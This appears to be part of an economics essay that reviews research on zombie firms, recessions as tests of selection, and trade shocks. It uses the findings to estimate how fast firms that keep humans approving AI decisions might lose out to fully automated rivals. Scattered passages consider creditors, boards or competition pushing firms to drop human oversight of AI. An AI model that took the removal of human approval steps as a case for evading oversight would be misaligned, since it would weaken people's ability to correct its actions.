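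Caballero and colleagues found 120 rescues described in Japanese newspapers between 1990 and 2004. Banks forgave debt in 44 of them and cut interest in 36. By the cheap-credit test, zombies made up between 5% and 15% of listed firms until 1993 and more than 25% in every year after 1994.

Zombies' share of assets rose much more in industries sheltered from foreign rivals. Between 1981–1993 and 1996–2002, it rose from about 3% to 10% in manufacturing, but from 4% to 20% in construction. Caballero and colleagues suggest that propping up manufacturers against global competition would have cost too much. Foreign companies took over many of the troubled carmakers instead. Construction had also suffered more from the fall in land prices, so competition may explain only part of the difference.

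Lending to a weak firm may rise because the firm asks for more or because its bank is weak. Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini (2017), in *Credit misallocation during the European financial crisis*, separated the two explanations using records of almost all lending to Italian companies from 2004 to 2013. Italian firms typically borrow from several banks, so they could compare how a strong bank and a weak one treated the same firm in the same year.

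Total bank credit shrank by almost 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. The annual growth rate of credit to zombies was 2 percentage points higher at banks with below-median capital than at stronger ones. The weak banks were also less likely to end a lending relationship, especially with a zombie. Before 2008, when banks had less reason to worry about their capital, there was no such difference. This is good evidence that banks keep lending to zombies partly to protect themselves.

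The simple averages for Asia are less striking. Hofmann and colleagues find that bad loans made up 5.2% of lending at zombies' banks and 4.4% at other firms' banks, and that the two groups of banks had almost the same capital ratios. Zombies nevertheless paid less interest than healthy firms, at 5.4% compared with 6.0%.

Low interest rates can also keep weak firms going. Banerjee and Hofmann estimate that falling rates explain about 17% of the rise in zombies since the mid-1980s. Raising rates may not reverse this, because it can strengthen a bank's motive to hide its losses, according to research by Albuquerque and Mao that Hofmann and colleagues cite. Listed zombies also get support from shareholders, raising new share capital worth 7.2% of their assets a year, compared with 5.6% at other firms, though a few large share issues account for much of this.

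### Insolvency reform

Slow, costly bankruptcy gives creditors another reason to wait. Across 14 countries, Adalet McGowan and colleagues find that zombies hold a larger share of capital where insolvency law delays closure or restructuring, although the link is only weakly significant. In follow-up research, they find that reforms lowering these barriers may shrink that share, partly by helping weak firms recover.

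*Fear the walking dead*, by Gouveia and Osterhold, studies one of the OECD countries that had reduced such barriers most. It reports that lower barriers made exit work better and also helped the most productive zombies restructure. According to *Confronting the zombies*, by Andrews, Adalet and Millot, there is room for more reform, including reducing the personal cost to entrepreneurs whose firms fail.

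Insolvency reform can therefore speed up the disappearance of a costly practice by making some firms that use it close sooner and leading others to drop it. A creditor negotiating new terms could ask a firm to give up human oversight, just as it might ask the firm to sell a loss-making division.

### Whether zombies hold back healthy firms

A zombie firm keeps workers whom a better firm might hire, and its sales hold down prices. Healthy firms then face higher wages and lower revenue, so they have less reason to expand, and new firms have less reason to enter. If this crowding out is strong, evergreening slows market selection by limiting the growth of strong firms as well as keeping weak ones open.

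Caballero and colleagues found that healthy Japanese firms invested and hired less in industries where zombies held a larger share of the assets. They estimate that, because zombies had become more common than in the 1980s, a typical healthy wholesaler's investment over ten years was lower by an amount equal to 43% of its capital. A more cautious calculation gives 17%, which is more than a normal year's investment.

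Adalet McGowan and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine countries between 2003 and 2013. In industries where zombies' share of capital was 10 percentage points higher, healthy firms' capital grew 1.3 points a year more slowly relative to that of zombies, and their employment grew 0.4 points more slowly.

Zombies also seem to weaken the link between a firm's productivity and its capital growth. The estimates imply that in an industry without zombies, a firm with a 10-log-point productivity lead expanded its capital about 0.8 points a year faster than the average firm. Where zombies held a fifth of the capital, the advantage was only 0.5 points.

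Schivardi and colleagues object that a bad year for an industry can produce the main result without any crowding out. Suppose firms' performance scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and firms that score below zero are zombies. A downturn then lowers every score by 4.4 points.

| | Before the downturn | After the downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms that are zombies | 10% | 20% |
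| Average score of healthy firms | 14.8 | 11.9 |
| Average score of zombies | −4.7 | −5.6 |
| Gap | 19.5 | 17.5 |

The downturn hurts every firm equally, but healthy firms seem to lose more because the firms that drop below zero become the best of the zombies and keep that small group's average from falling as much. A researcher comparing the two years would find more zombies and a smaller lead for healthy firms, and might conclude that the zombies had caused the change.

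Caballero and colleagues had anticipated a simpler version of this objection. They adjusted for anything that affected all firms in an industry equally in a given year, and argued that bad conditions could explain the rest only if they hurt healthy firms more than zombies, which seems to happen in the example. Because the adjustment leaves only a comparison between healthy firms and zombies, cheap loans that help zombies grow can also look like harm to healthy firms.

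The objection applies most directly to the OECD study, which identifies zombies by their profits, and less directly to the Japanese study, which uses interest payments. Caballero and colleagues found no crowding out when they ran a similar regression on American firms for 1995 to 2004. That counts against a purely mechanical explanation, though poor data on American firms' debts made zombies hard to identify. When they adjusted for each firm's sales growth, their investment result for Japan held, but their employment result was no longer statistically significant.

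To get around the problem, Schivardi and colleagues replaced the number of zombies with the strength of the local banks. A typical Italian bank lends in many provinces and industries, so a slump in one of them should hardly affect its capital. The study found that weak banks helped zombies grow but had a negligible effect on the growth of healthy firms' wage bills, capital and revenue. Keeping zombies open may have supported other firms by preserving jobs and supply chains.

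Weak banks did affect which firms failed. Schivardi and colleagues estimate that raising the weaker banks' capital to the median would have increased zombies' yearly failure rate by 0.4 percentage points and lowered healthy firms' rate by the same amount. The extra capital would have prevented about a fifth of healthy firms' failures and raised yearly output growth by 0.2 to 0.35 percentage points, at a time when output was falling by almost 2% a year.

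This is the best test of crowding out among these studies, but it comes from one deep recession, when healthy firms had few customers and little reason to expand anyway. Zombie firms might do more harm in a boom, when firms compete for workers. *Does Zombie Lending Impair Innovation* (2024) still describes researchers as divided on the question.

Estimates for whole economies have a similar weakness. Banerjee and Hofmann calculate that the spread of zombies since the late 1980s may have lowered annual productivity growth by about 1 percentage point, half of the total slowdown. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they predict each country's zombie share from its mix of industries and the worldwide zombie share in each industry. But a worldwide slump in mining, for example, would both create zombies and directly lower productivity in countries that depend on mining.

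### How long zombies last

Banerjee and Hofmann identified 12,727 cases of firms becoming zombies since the mid-1980s. By 2017, about 60% had left zombie status, about 25% had left the market through bankruptcy, merger or takeover, and the rest were still zombies. A firm needs only two years of better interest cover or a higher Tobin's q to leave zombie status, so some of the firms counted as recovered may still have been unable to cover their interest.

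The median time spent as a zombie was seven years, counted from when a firm first met the test. This seems to measure the time to recovery and exclude firms that closed before recovering, so the typical spell may have been shorter. In 2017, about 85% of zombies remained zombies from one year to the next, up from 70% in the late 1980s. At the 2017 rate, half would recover or close in a little over four years.

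Many recoveries did not last. In 2017, a recovered firm had a 17% chance of becoming a zombie again within a year, up from 5% in 2005. A firm that had never been a zombie had about a 3% chance of becoming one.

Zombie firms in emerging Asia seem to last even longer. Hofmann and colleagues find that 93% to 95% of them are still zombies a year later. At 95%, half would still be zombies after 13 years. Part of this persistence comes from the definition, because a firm must cover its interest for three years in a row before it loses the label.

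In Banerjee and Hofmann's data, an average of 9% of zombie firms left the market each year, compared with 4% of other firms. But the zombies' exit rate fell from around 15% in the late 1990s to 5% by the end of the period, and since 2000 they have been almost as likely to survive as other firms.

On average, the zombies that left the market were more productive and made smaller losses than those that stayed. They also had more debt, at 29% of assets compared with 21%. Similarly, Caballero and colleagues cite research on Japan which found that, in many industries, the firms that closed were more productive than the survivors. An inefficient firm with patient creditors or little debt can therefore outlast a more productive one.

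Zombies shrank even while they stayed open. The average listed zombie cut its workforce by about 7% a year, while other firms grew theirs by nearly 4% on average. After seven years at those rates, a zombie would have 40% fewer workers and be less than half its original size relative to other firms. The gap between medians was smaller. The median zombie's workforce shrank by 4.8% a year and the median other firm's grew by 1.5%, which implies a relative decline of about a third over seven years.

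A firm that kept humans in control of its AI systems could likewise stay open for years after it stopped making a profit, while losing much of its market share. If its only handicap were a 10% loss of output, it would probably decline more slowly than the firms in these figures, since listed zombies were about half as productive as other firms. But if lenders expected the loss of output from human control to grow as AI improved, they would have little reason to wait for a recovery, unless admitting the loss on the loan would endanger the bank itself.

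## Recessions as tests of selection

A recession cuts sales at most firms at once, so it tests how long weak firms can last when customers, lenders and owners all have less money. Caballero and Hammour (1994), in *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions*, argue that falling demand forces the least productive plants to close and leaves the industry with more productive ones. This idea, known as the cleansing hypothesis, goes back to Joseph Schumpeter. Unlike some earlier economists, Caballero and Hammour do not conclude that recessions are desirable.

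In their model, every plant uses the best technology available when its owners built it and never improves. All plants have the same running costs, which the model sets at 1, so a plant of age a closes when its revenue falls to that level:

P(t) × A(t − a) = 1

Here P is the price of the product at time t, and A(t − a) is the output of a plant built a years earlier. Newer plants produce more, which pushes the price down until each older plant has to close. In the version Caballero and Hammour fitted to American manufacturing, technology improves by 2.8% a year and plants close after at most 7.4 years. The oldest plant is therefore about 21 log points less productive than the newest. If a recession pushes the price 5% below its usual path, plants close nearly two years early, because technology takes that long to improve by 5%.

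Selection is far harsher in this model than in the survival studies. A plant that started 10 log points behind other new plants would last less than four years.

When the Great Depression began, many small American car plants still relied on skilled craftsmen, while others had adopted mass production. Caballero and Hammour cite research by Bresnahan and Raff, who found that plant closures caused a third of the industry's job losses and mostly hit the less productive craft plants. Sixty plants closed between 1929 and 1931, and 13 opened. Most of the closed plants never reopened, so the slump permanently reduced craft production.

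### How recessions can spare weak firms or kill good ones

An industry can also shrink by building fewer new plants. Suppose 15% of plants fail or wear out each year and investors normally replace them. If spending on the product falls by 10%, investors can replace fewer plants. The price then stays on its usual path, and the old plants are unaffected. Caballero and Hammour call this insulation. In their model it is complete if a new plant costs the same however many others investors are building. With the values above, spending could then fall by almost 18% a year before any plant had to close early.

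If building quickly costs more, investors keep building new plants during a slump to avoid an expensive rush afterwards, which leaves old plants less protected from the downturn. In American manufacturing between 1972 and 1986, job cuts responded more strongly than job creation to changes in output, so this protection was far from complete. But figures on job cuts do not show whether the weaker plants made them.

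Credit shortages may close the wrong firms. Barlevy argues that the most productive businesses are often the most short of credit, so a recession can move workers towards less productive firms. Osotimehin and Pappadà disagree. In their model, which matches American data on closures, productivity and credit, recessions still remove weak firms, though less effectively after a financial shock (summarised in LSE Business Review, *The 'cleansing effect' of recessions*, 2017). *Creative Destruction and Development* (Caballero and Hammour, 2000) concluded that crises seem to freeze restructuring, and linked this to tight credit.

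Ouyang argues that recessions also close promising young firms before their owners can find out how good the firms are. In Jovanovic's theory, owners need several years of results to learn this.

Mass closures can also harm healthy firms by disrupting supply chains and reducing the supply of credit. In *Schumpeter meets Goldilocks*, González, Moral-Benito and Soler (2023) found that more closures in Spain were associated with faster TFP growth when exit rates were low, but with slower growth when exit rates were very high.

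### American factories before and during the Great Recession

Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger (2014), in *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, tested the cleansing hypothesis on 2.2 million yearly observations of American factories from 1981 to 2010. They used much the same records as Decker and colleagues and measured revenue productivity. They then added the change in unemployment in each factory's state:

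next year's job growth = (β + δ × rise in state unemployment) × productivity gap + other effects

If δ is positive, growth follows productivity more closely when unemployment is rising. They estimated a similar equation for closures and let both links differ in 2007–2009. They adjusted for each year's national average, so the estimates rely on differences in how states were doing at the same time.

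The table compares a plant one standard deviation above its industry's average productivity with a plant one standard deviation below it. The first plant is about twice as productive as the second, a gap of 72 log points. The growth and closure figures follow from the published coefficients.

| Change in state unemployment over the year | Gap in yearly job growth | Gap in yearly chance of closing | Industry productivity gain from reallocation |
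|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 points | 4.3 points | 2.1 log points |
| Up 1 point, earlier downturns | 13.0 points | 5.0 points | 2.4 log points |
| Up 3 points, earlier downturns | 16.2 points | 6.3 points | 2.9 log points |
| Up 1 point, Great Recession | 13.0 points | 5.2 points | 2.3 log points |
| Up 3 points, Great Recession | 11.9 points | 4.5 points | 2.1 log points |

Before 2007, a sharp downturn widened the growth gap between strong and weak plants by nearly 5 points. Most of the increase came from closures. Among plants that stayed open, the link between productivity and growth clearly strengthened only at those owned by young firms.

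In the Great Recession the pattern reversed. Weak plants still fared worse than strong ones, but the gap was smaller in the states with the worst downturns.

The final column overstates the lasting gain because it holds each plant's productivity fixed while jobs move. Decker and colleagues found that 30% to 40% of a typical productivity gap disappears within a year.

Young firms account for much of the change. In earlier sharp downturns, the growth gap between their strong and weak plants was over 25 points, compared with about 21 in the Great Recession. For mature firms, the coefficients imply that the gap fell from about 12 points to 10. These estimates by age are imprecise because only a fifth of the plants belonged to young firms.

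The Great Recession also moved fewer jobs between employers. Across the private sector, a one-point rise in a state's unemployment rate in earlier downturns was associated with 1.2 points more job destruction and 0.6 points less job creation, so total reallocation rose. In the Great Recession, the same rise was associated with only 0.8 points more destruction and 1.0 points less creation, so reallocation fell. A collapse in hiring by new and growing firms fits the insulation argument, because such a collapse leaves existing firms with fewer rivals.

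Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger suspect the financial crisis was responsible, because young firms depend heavily on credit, but they did not test this. Banks' support for zombie borrowers may also have contributed. The long-run decline in responsiveness is a less convincing explanation, because growth followed productivity at least as closely as before in states where unemployment was steady.

The results hold when the researchers exclude the severe recession of 1981–83, and when they use each plant's energy use to adjust for idle machinery. But the evidence for the reversal comes from only three years of data. The reversal is statistically significant at the usual 5% level for closures, but only at the 10% level for overall growth.

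Evidence from factories may also not apply well to offices and shops. *Productivity growth over the business cycle* finds that recessions moved jobs towards more productive firms in manufacturing but not in services, and that the effect was weaker when firms kept workers they did not currently need. If the two sectors do differ in this way, an accounting firm that keeps humans in control of its AI systems may be at less risk in a recession than a factory with the same oversight cost.

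### The pandemic and government support

In 2020 sales collapsed, but governments paid wages, guaranteed loans and postponed taxes on an unusual scale. Bankruptcies were low in many countries (*Firm bankruptcies and start-up activity in Switzerland during the COVID-19 crisis*).

*On the Cleansing Effect of Recessions and Government Policy* (Kozeniauskas, Moreira and Santos, 2021) matches Portuguese surveys from the first months of the pandemic to firms' accounts. Nearly a third of the 6,939 firms in the sample lost more than 75% of their sales at some point between April and July 2020. Yet records covering a much larger population of firms show no rise in closures over the following year.

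Productivity was also less closely tied to closure during the pandemic. In the four years before it, a firm one standard deviation more productive than another was 0.7 percentage points less likely to close within a year. Between April 2020 and March 2021, the difference was 0.4 points. Neither difference is trivial given the average closure rate of 2.5%.

Less productive firms used more government support, even compared with firms whose sales had fallen equally. About 20% of firms suspended their loan repayments, for example, but a firm one standard deviation more productive was 6.6 percentage points less likely to do so. Support may therefore have kept weak firms open, though these findings don't show how many would have closed without it.

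Less productive Portuguese firms still made larger cuts to their active workforce, although their sales fell by about as much as those of more productive firms. Kozeniauskas and colleagues suggest that the recession forced these firms to use labour more efficiently. If so, it raised productivity partly through changes inside surviving firms, as import competition did in the iron ore mines. But the survey did not count furloughed workers as active, and the state paid most of their wages, so some of the cuts may have been temporary.

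Less productive firms were also more likely to close in other countries. *Productivity and firm exit during the COVID‑19 crisis* (Muzi, Jolevski and colleagues, 2022) found this in surveys from many countries. *Relative Productivity and SME Closure During COVID-19* (Pandit and Stratton, 2026) found it among 9,040 small and medium-sized firms in 20 European countries, but exceptionally productive firms were no safer than merely good ones. The second study counted firms that the surveyors could not reach as closed, though some may still have been trading.

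It is less clear whether selection became stronger or weaker. *Employment dynamics across firms during COVID‑19*, an OECD study of 12 countries, found that jobs continued to move towards more productive firms, but less so than in 2019. *Competition and firm recovery post-COVID-19* found that in 23 emerging and developing economies this shift was stronger than before the crisis, and strongest in countries with more competition.

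The two studies measure different things in different countries, so both may be right. The OECD study also found that wage subsidies did not distort the movement of jobs towards productive firms, while the other warns that government support may harm competition. Evidence from single countries is less favourable to the subsidies. Spain's scheme covered about 4.4 million workers and delayed their movement to more productive firms, according to research cited in the Regional Studies Association's *Productivity, geography and firm survival* (2025). The OECD's *An Assessment of Job Retention Support During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) finds that the least productive firms in Belgium made the most use of such support.

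### The later rise in insolvencies

If support only postponed failures, insolvencies should have risen once it ended. Dörr, Licht and Murmann (2021) found in *Small firms and the COVID-19 insolvency gap* that Germany's aid had created a backlog of insolvencies, especially among small firms that were already financially weak.

German insolvencies have since risen steeply. About 25,000 companies became insolvent between August 2025 and July 2026, the most since 2014, according to central bank figures in EconoTimes' *Bundesbank Says German Insolvencies Hit Highest Level Since 2014* (2026). The Halle Institute for Economic Research, which counts only partnerships and corporations, found 4,996 insolvencies in the second quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly figure since 2005, according to Xinhua's *German corporate insolvencies hit 21-year high in Q2* (2026). The institute's September count was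 85% above its September average for 2016–2019.

Insolvency trends elsewhere are mixed. New Zealand was heading for its worst year for insolvencies since the global financial crisis, according to the Otago Daily Times (*Insolvencies on track for worst year since global financial crisis*). Australia had 14,152 insolvencies in the year to June 2026, and although the rate had dipped slightly, it was still above its long-term average (Brownlee, 2026, *Company insolvencies climb to 14,152 for FY2025–26*). In England and Wales, insolvencies fell by 6% to 1,757 in October 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Company insolvencies fall to 1,757 in October as administrations jump 28%*).

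Some of these failures may be the delayed ones, but the pandemic began more than six years ago and firms have had new problems since. Xinhua's *German business insolvencies rise 6.9 pct in first 7 months* (2026) attributes the rise to a long period of economic weakness and high energy and labour costs. The counts do not record productivity, so they cannot show whether the least productive firms are the ones failing.

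Even now, few German firms become insolvent each year. Transport and storage had the highest rate in the first seven months of 2026, at 85.5 insolvencies per 10,000 companies, equivalent to about 1.5% a year. Many other firms close without becoming insolvent.

### How much a severe shock adds

The American estimates are the best basis for quantifying how recessions affect selection, because they use the same method for good and bad years. The table shows them for a plant 10 log points less productive than another.

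| | Slower job growth per year | Extra chance of closing per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady unemployment | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Unemployment up 3 points, earlier downturns | 2.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Unemployment up 3 points, Great Recession | 1.7 points | 0.6 points |

An ordinary severe recession therefore increases the weaker plant's disadvantage in job growth by about 0.65 percentage points a year, or roughly 40%. Like Decker and colleagues' growth rates, these figures count a closure as a 200% loss of jobs. If a closure counted as a 100% loss, the recession would raise the disadvantage from about 1.0 point a year to 1.4. Survey errors shrink all these estimates, but they should affect the 40% much less, provided they are about as common in bad years as in good ones.

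The extra selection in a recession may not outlast the business cycle. In the equation, falling unemployment weakens the link between productivity and growth as much as rising unemployment strengthens it. If unemployment rises by 3 points and later falls by 3 points, smaller losses in the recovery offset the weaker plant's extra losses in the slump. Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger assumed this symmetry without testing it. If it holds, the 1.6 points for a year of steady unemployment is also the long-run average, and a severe recession mainly brings forward losses that the weaker plant would have suffered later.

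## Trade liberalisation as a natural experiment

A tariff cut is a good test of how competition affects weak firms because it usually lasts and exposes some industries far more than others, whereas a recession hurts most industries at once and then passes. Researchers can compare industries that lost a high tariff with industries that had little protection to lose, and no single firm chose the size or date of the cut.

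Governments don't set tariffs at random, though. Declining industries may win more protection, so the industries with the largest tariff cuts might have shrunk anyway. Suppose an industry's workforce fell by 1% a year before a reform and by 2.5% a year after it. The reform caused at most the extra 1.5 percentage points, and even those might reflect a worldwide slump in demand for the product. The effect of tariff cuts is also harder to isolate in poorer countries, where governments often make them during a crisis and change many other policies at the same time.

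### Canada after 1989

Trefler (2004), in *The Long and Short of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement*, studied a reform that largely avoids these problems. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1989, and Canada did not adopt it in response to a crisis or as part of a wider package. In 1988 Canada's tariff on American manufactures averaged 8.1% and exceeded 10% in a quarter of Canadian industries.

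Trefler compared the growth of 213 industries from 1988 to 1996 with their growth from 1980 to 1986. Each period began a year before a business peak, went through a deep recession and ended in a long expansion, so the business cycle should affect both about equally. Trefler also adjusted for how the same industries were doing in the United States.

The table gives the estimated effect of Canada's tariff cuts on the most exposed third of industries, where tariffs on American goods fell by 10 percentage points on average.

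| Effect over eight years | Whole industry | Plants open throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −12% | −12% |
| Labour productivity | +15% | +8% |

Plants that stayed open raised their own productivity by about 8%, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Trefler attributes much of the remaining gain to high-productivity plants taking market share from weaker ones, which shrank or closed. On that reading, survivors' own improvements account for about half of the total gain. The data are not a reliable record of which plants opened and closed, but an earlier version of *The Long and Short of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement* estimates that the number of plants fell by about 10% in industries with large tariff cuts.

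Canadian factory surveys did not record capital, so these figures measure value added per hour, not TFP. Some of the gain may come from a change in the workforce. Earnings rose by about 5% in the exposed industries, apparently in part because workers with less seniority lost their jobs first. If the entire rise reflects better workers, the productivity gain falls from 15% to 10%.

One job in eight is a heavy loss for the people affected, but it amounts to only about 1.5% of jobs a year. Removing a 10% tariff cuts the price of an American product from $110 to $100, so Canadian plants had to compete with products that were 9% cheaper. In response, imports from the United States in these industries rose by about 70%. Even so, the exposed industries kept seven-eighths of the jobs they would otherwise have had.

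A firm that kept humans in control while its rivals cut their costs by 9% would face a similar price gap. It would probably lose business faster than the average Canadian plant did, because the tariff cut gave no advantage to other Canadian plants, whereas the firm would be at a disadvantage to all its rivals if they all automated. The Canadian figures also average over strong and weak plants and include tariff cuts that took effect only shortly before 1996.

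The United States also cut its tariffs on Canadian goods. In the Canadian industries that gained most from this, plants that stayed open throughout the period raised their labour productivity by 14%. Trefler reports that a student, Lileeva, used data on which plants exported and found that the American cuts increased employment at exporters and greatly reduced it at other Canadian plants, as Melitz's model predicts. Plants can therefore improve when they gain access to new customers, as well as when competition threatens them.

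### Which plants imports close

Bernard, Jensen and Schott (2006), in *Survival of the best fit*, used American records to study closures among about 245,000 manufacturing plants over four five-year periods between 1977 and 1997. They measured each industry's exposure to imports from countries, including China and India, whose income per person was below 5% of the American level.

About 27% of plants closed in a typical five-year period. The closure rate was 2.2 percentage points higher in industries where low-wage countries' market share was one standard deviation (4.7 points) higher. The same regression implies that a plant 10 log points less productive than another was about 0.8 points more likely to close within five years, close to the estimate from the eleven plain products. A one-standard-deviation difference in import exposure therefore added as much risk of closure as being 29 log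 points less productive.

These estimates may be too low. When Bernard and colleagues used tariffs and freight costs to isolate the changes in imports that came from cheaper trade, the estimated effect on closure was roughly ten times as large. They thought errors in their measure of exposure might explain the difference and relied on the smaller figures.

Surviving plants in exposed industries also grew more slowly. Bernard and colleagues put the difference at 2 percentage points a year for the same increase in imports, but in their table they define growth as the change over five years, which would make the difference 0.4 points a year.

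Low-wage imports mainly increased the risk of closure for plants that used a lot of labour and little equipment. They did not clearly increase the added risk that came with low productivity. At average exposure to these imports, a plant one standard deviation more capital-intensive than average was 1.3 percentage points less likely to close. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, the difference was 2.8 points. Bernard and colleagues' explanation is that labour-intensive plants tend to make the kinds of goods that poor countries also make, such as simple clothing. Even a well-run American shirt factory might be unable to match the low wages of its foreign rivals.

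Some of the American plants reduced their exposure to low-wage imports by changing what they made. Nearly 8% of surviving plants switched industries in each five-year period. Plants facing more of these imports were more likely to switch, and on average the plants that switched entered industries with less of this competition. AI may put similar pressure on firms that mainly sell routine human work, however efficiently they do it.

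Evidence from Colombia points to stronger selection on productivity itself. *Trade Reforms and Market Selection* compares industries whose tariffs changed by different amounts and finds that foreign competition strengthened the link between low productivity and closure, and that existing plants became more productive. The difference from the American result may come from the type of competition, since Colombia opened its markets to imports in general, including goods from rich countries.

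Chile opened its economy to trade in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Trade Liberalization, Exit, and Productivity Improvements* (Pavcnik, 2002) estimated the productivity of Chilean plants with a method that corrects for weak plants dropping out of the data when they close. Manufacturing productivity rose by about 19% over seven years. Roughly two-thirds of the gain came from business moving to more productive plants and one-third from improvements inside plants. Trade does not account for all of the gain, because much else in the economy was changing during those years.

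### How the iron ore mines changed

The Minnesota iron ore mines are the clearest case of surviving producers changing their practices under threat. Schmitz (2005), summarised by Syverson, had data on hours and output for each of the eight mines that made iron pellets, so he could measure how much of the productivity gain came from closing the least productive mines.

In the late 1970s, Brazilian iron ore pellets delivered to Chicago would have cost over 20% more than local ones. By the early 1980s, a slump in steelmaking had cut world ore prices, and Brazilian pellets cost over 20% less. Minnesota's output fell by about half between 1980 and 1982, and owners temporarily closed every mine while they considered shutting it permanently.

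| Year | Output per hour compared with 1980 | Share of the gain from within mines | Share from closing mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | no change | | |
| 1983 | +14% | 79% | 0% |
| 1984 | +55% | 93% | 0% |
| 1985 | +68% | 97% | 0% |
| 1987 | +122% | 77% | 6% |
| 1990 | +101% | 95% | 0% |

The rest of the gain came from shifts in working hours between the mines that stayed open. Closures never contributed more than 7%. One mine closed in 1986, but its productivity had been about average. Another closed in 1987 and reopened in 1990 without a union. Productivity did not double until 1987, slightly later than Syverson's summary suggests.

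The old work rules wasted labour. They barred machine operators from making even simple repairs and divided repair workers into nearly 30 job classifications, each restricted to its own tasks. Repair staff made up about half the workforce at many mines. The mines' own studies found that for every five operators allowed to maintain their machines, they needed two fewer repair workers. A mine with 100 operators and 100 repair workers could therefore produce the same output with 160 people, raising output per worker by 25%.

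The rules also kept machines idle while operators waited for the right repair worker. Changing the rules saved materials and capital as well as labour, because some equipment used fuel and supplies even when idle. In Canada's iron ore industry, which faced the same threat, TFP was 46% higher in 1988 than in 1981, so the gain in output per hour did not come only from replacing workers with machines.

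Schmitz found little support for other explanations. The mines adopted no major new technology, and investment was at a record low relative to output. The age and education mix of the Canadian workforce hardly changed. Iron ore producers in Australia and Brazil, which were not under the same pressure, made few gains in labour productivity during the 1980s. Within the United States, the mines that changed their work practices most also improved most.

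The mines could keep these rules for decades because they had the Great Lakes market to themselves. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) models the industry before the crisis as one where the company and the union divided the surplus profit. Schmitz adds that a new local mine would have faced the same union and local taxes, so it could not have undercut the existing mines.

An AI system waiting for a person to approve its next step is much like a machine waiting for a repair worker. But the mines' rules mostly protected jobs, and nobody expected them to prevent disasters. If oversight prevented costly mistakes, a firm under threat would have more reason to keep it.

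### Chinese imports and European firms

One industry facing ruin may not be typical. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, looked for the same effect across 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007. They combined company accounts with patent records and a survey of computers at individual workplaces. To separate the effect of imports from other changes, they used the removal of textile and clothing quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Industries with strict quotas stood to face a much larger increase in Chinese competition when the quotas ended than industries without them.

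Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) found that firms more exposed to Chinese imports applied for more patents, used more computers per worker and raised their TFP. They also improved their management and cut their prices, but earned less profit. Firms with few patents or low TFP shrank and closed faster than technologically advanced ones. Changes within firms and shifts in employment between them contributed about equally, and together explained roughly 15% of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007. Imports from rich countries had little or no effect.

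Campbell and Mau (2019), in *Trade Induced Technological Change*, reanalysed the data and dispute the finding on patents. Recorded patents per textile firm fell by about 96% between 1996 and 2005, whether or not quotas had protected the firm's industry. Incomplete records for the later years may explain part of this fall. The industries without quotas started with more patents, which matters because Bloom and colleagues used the logarithm of patents plus one so that they could include firms with none.

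Suppose firms average three patents in one group and one in the other, and both groups lose 96% of their patents. Adding one to each firm's count makes the first group's average fall by 72%, from 4 to 1.12, and the second's by 48%, from 2 to 1.04. The group that started with fewer patents seems to have done better, although both lost the same proportion. When Campbell and Mau adjusted for each firm's earlier patents, or for industry trends, the effect of Chinese competition on patents was no longer statistically significant.

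The result for TFP held up better, though not in every test. But firms facing more Chinese competition did not have higher value added per worker, and their sales per worker were lower. If they had become much more efficient, their value added per worker would probably have risen, unless falling prices hid the gain.

Results from North America also conflict with the European result. Campbell and Mau cite work by Autor and colleagues and by Hombert and Matray that found less patenting in the United States as Chinese competition rose. They also cite work by Kueng and colleagues that found fewer improvements to production processes in Canada. In theory, moderate competition could encourage innovation while intense competition leaves firms too little profit to pay for it. Campbell and Mau doubt that this explains the difference, because China's share of the market was similar in Europe and the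 United States.

So import competition may not make firms more inventive. But most of this dispute is about patents, and a firm can cut costs without inventing anything. When miners began repairing their own machines, they were doing work that someone else at the mine already knew how to do. Dropping a human approval step would be a similar change, and a firm too short of money to develop new products might be especially quick to make it.

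### How long adjustment took

The four episodes with a measured split between survivors and reallocation give a rough idea of the pace and form of adjustment.

| Episode | Period | What happened to exposed producers | Survivors' own share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, all manufacturing | 7 years | Business moved to more productive plants | about one-third |
| Canada, most exposed industries | 8 years | 12% fewer jobs, about 10% fewer plants | about half |
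| Europe, Chinese imports | 7 years | Low-tech firms shrank and closed faster | about half (disputed) |
| Minnesota iron ore | 7 years | Output halved in two years; two of eight mines later closed, one temporarily | about three-quarters |

The gains are in different measures, so the last column is only a rough comparison. A plant can raise its productivity without changing its practices, by dropping its simplest products or buying parts from abroad, and Bloom and colleagues found that European firms did some of both.

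Even large competitive shocks seldom removed most of the exposed producers within a decade. The Canadian estimates suggest a loss of roughly a tenth of plants and jobs in eight years. Iron ore output collapsed much faster, but mainly because steelmakers needed less ore, and most of the mines that stayed open later returned to their 1980 output.

Practices could change much sooner. The mines' productivity had not improved by 1982, but it was 14% higher in 1983 and 55% higher in 1984. Once managers and workers believed the mines might close for good, they took about two years to make changes they had put off for decades.

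Some of those changes required the union's agreement, but a board might not need that agreement to abolish a sign-off procedure. Oversight written into a labour contract or a law would be harder to remove, but the miners also gave up contractual rules when they thought they would otherwise lose their jobs.

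## Surveys and firm data on the productivity gap that AI creates

How fast a firm loses ground depends on the size of its disadvantage. AI can create one gap between firms that use it and firms that do not, and another, among the firms that use it, between those that keep people in control of its decisions and those that do not. Suppose an insurer without AI settles 100 claims a day, an insurer whose staff approve every decision the AI makes settles 130, and a fully automated insurer settles 143. The insurer with human approval is 26 log points ahead of the one without AI and 10 behind the fully automated one, and only the 10-point gap is due to human oversight.

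The claim from AI safety is about oversight, but nearly all the data compare users of AI with non-users.

### How many firms use AI

AI adoption is rising quickly, though the figures depend heavily on what the survey asks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025, about 10% reported this. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

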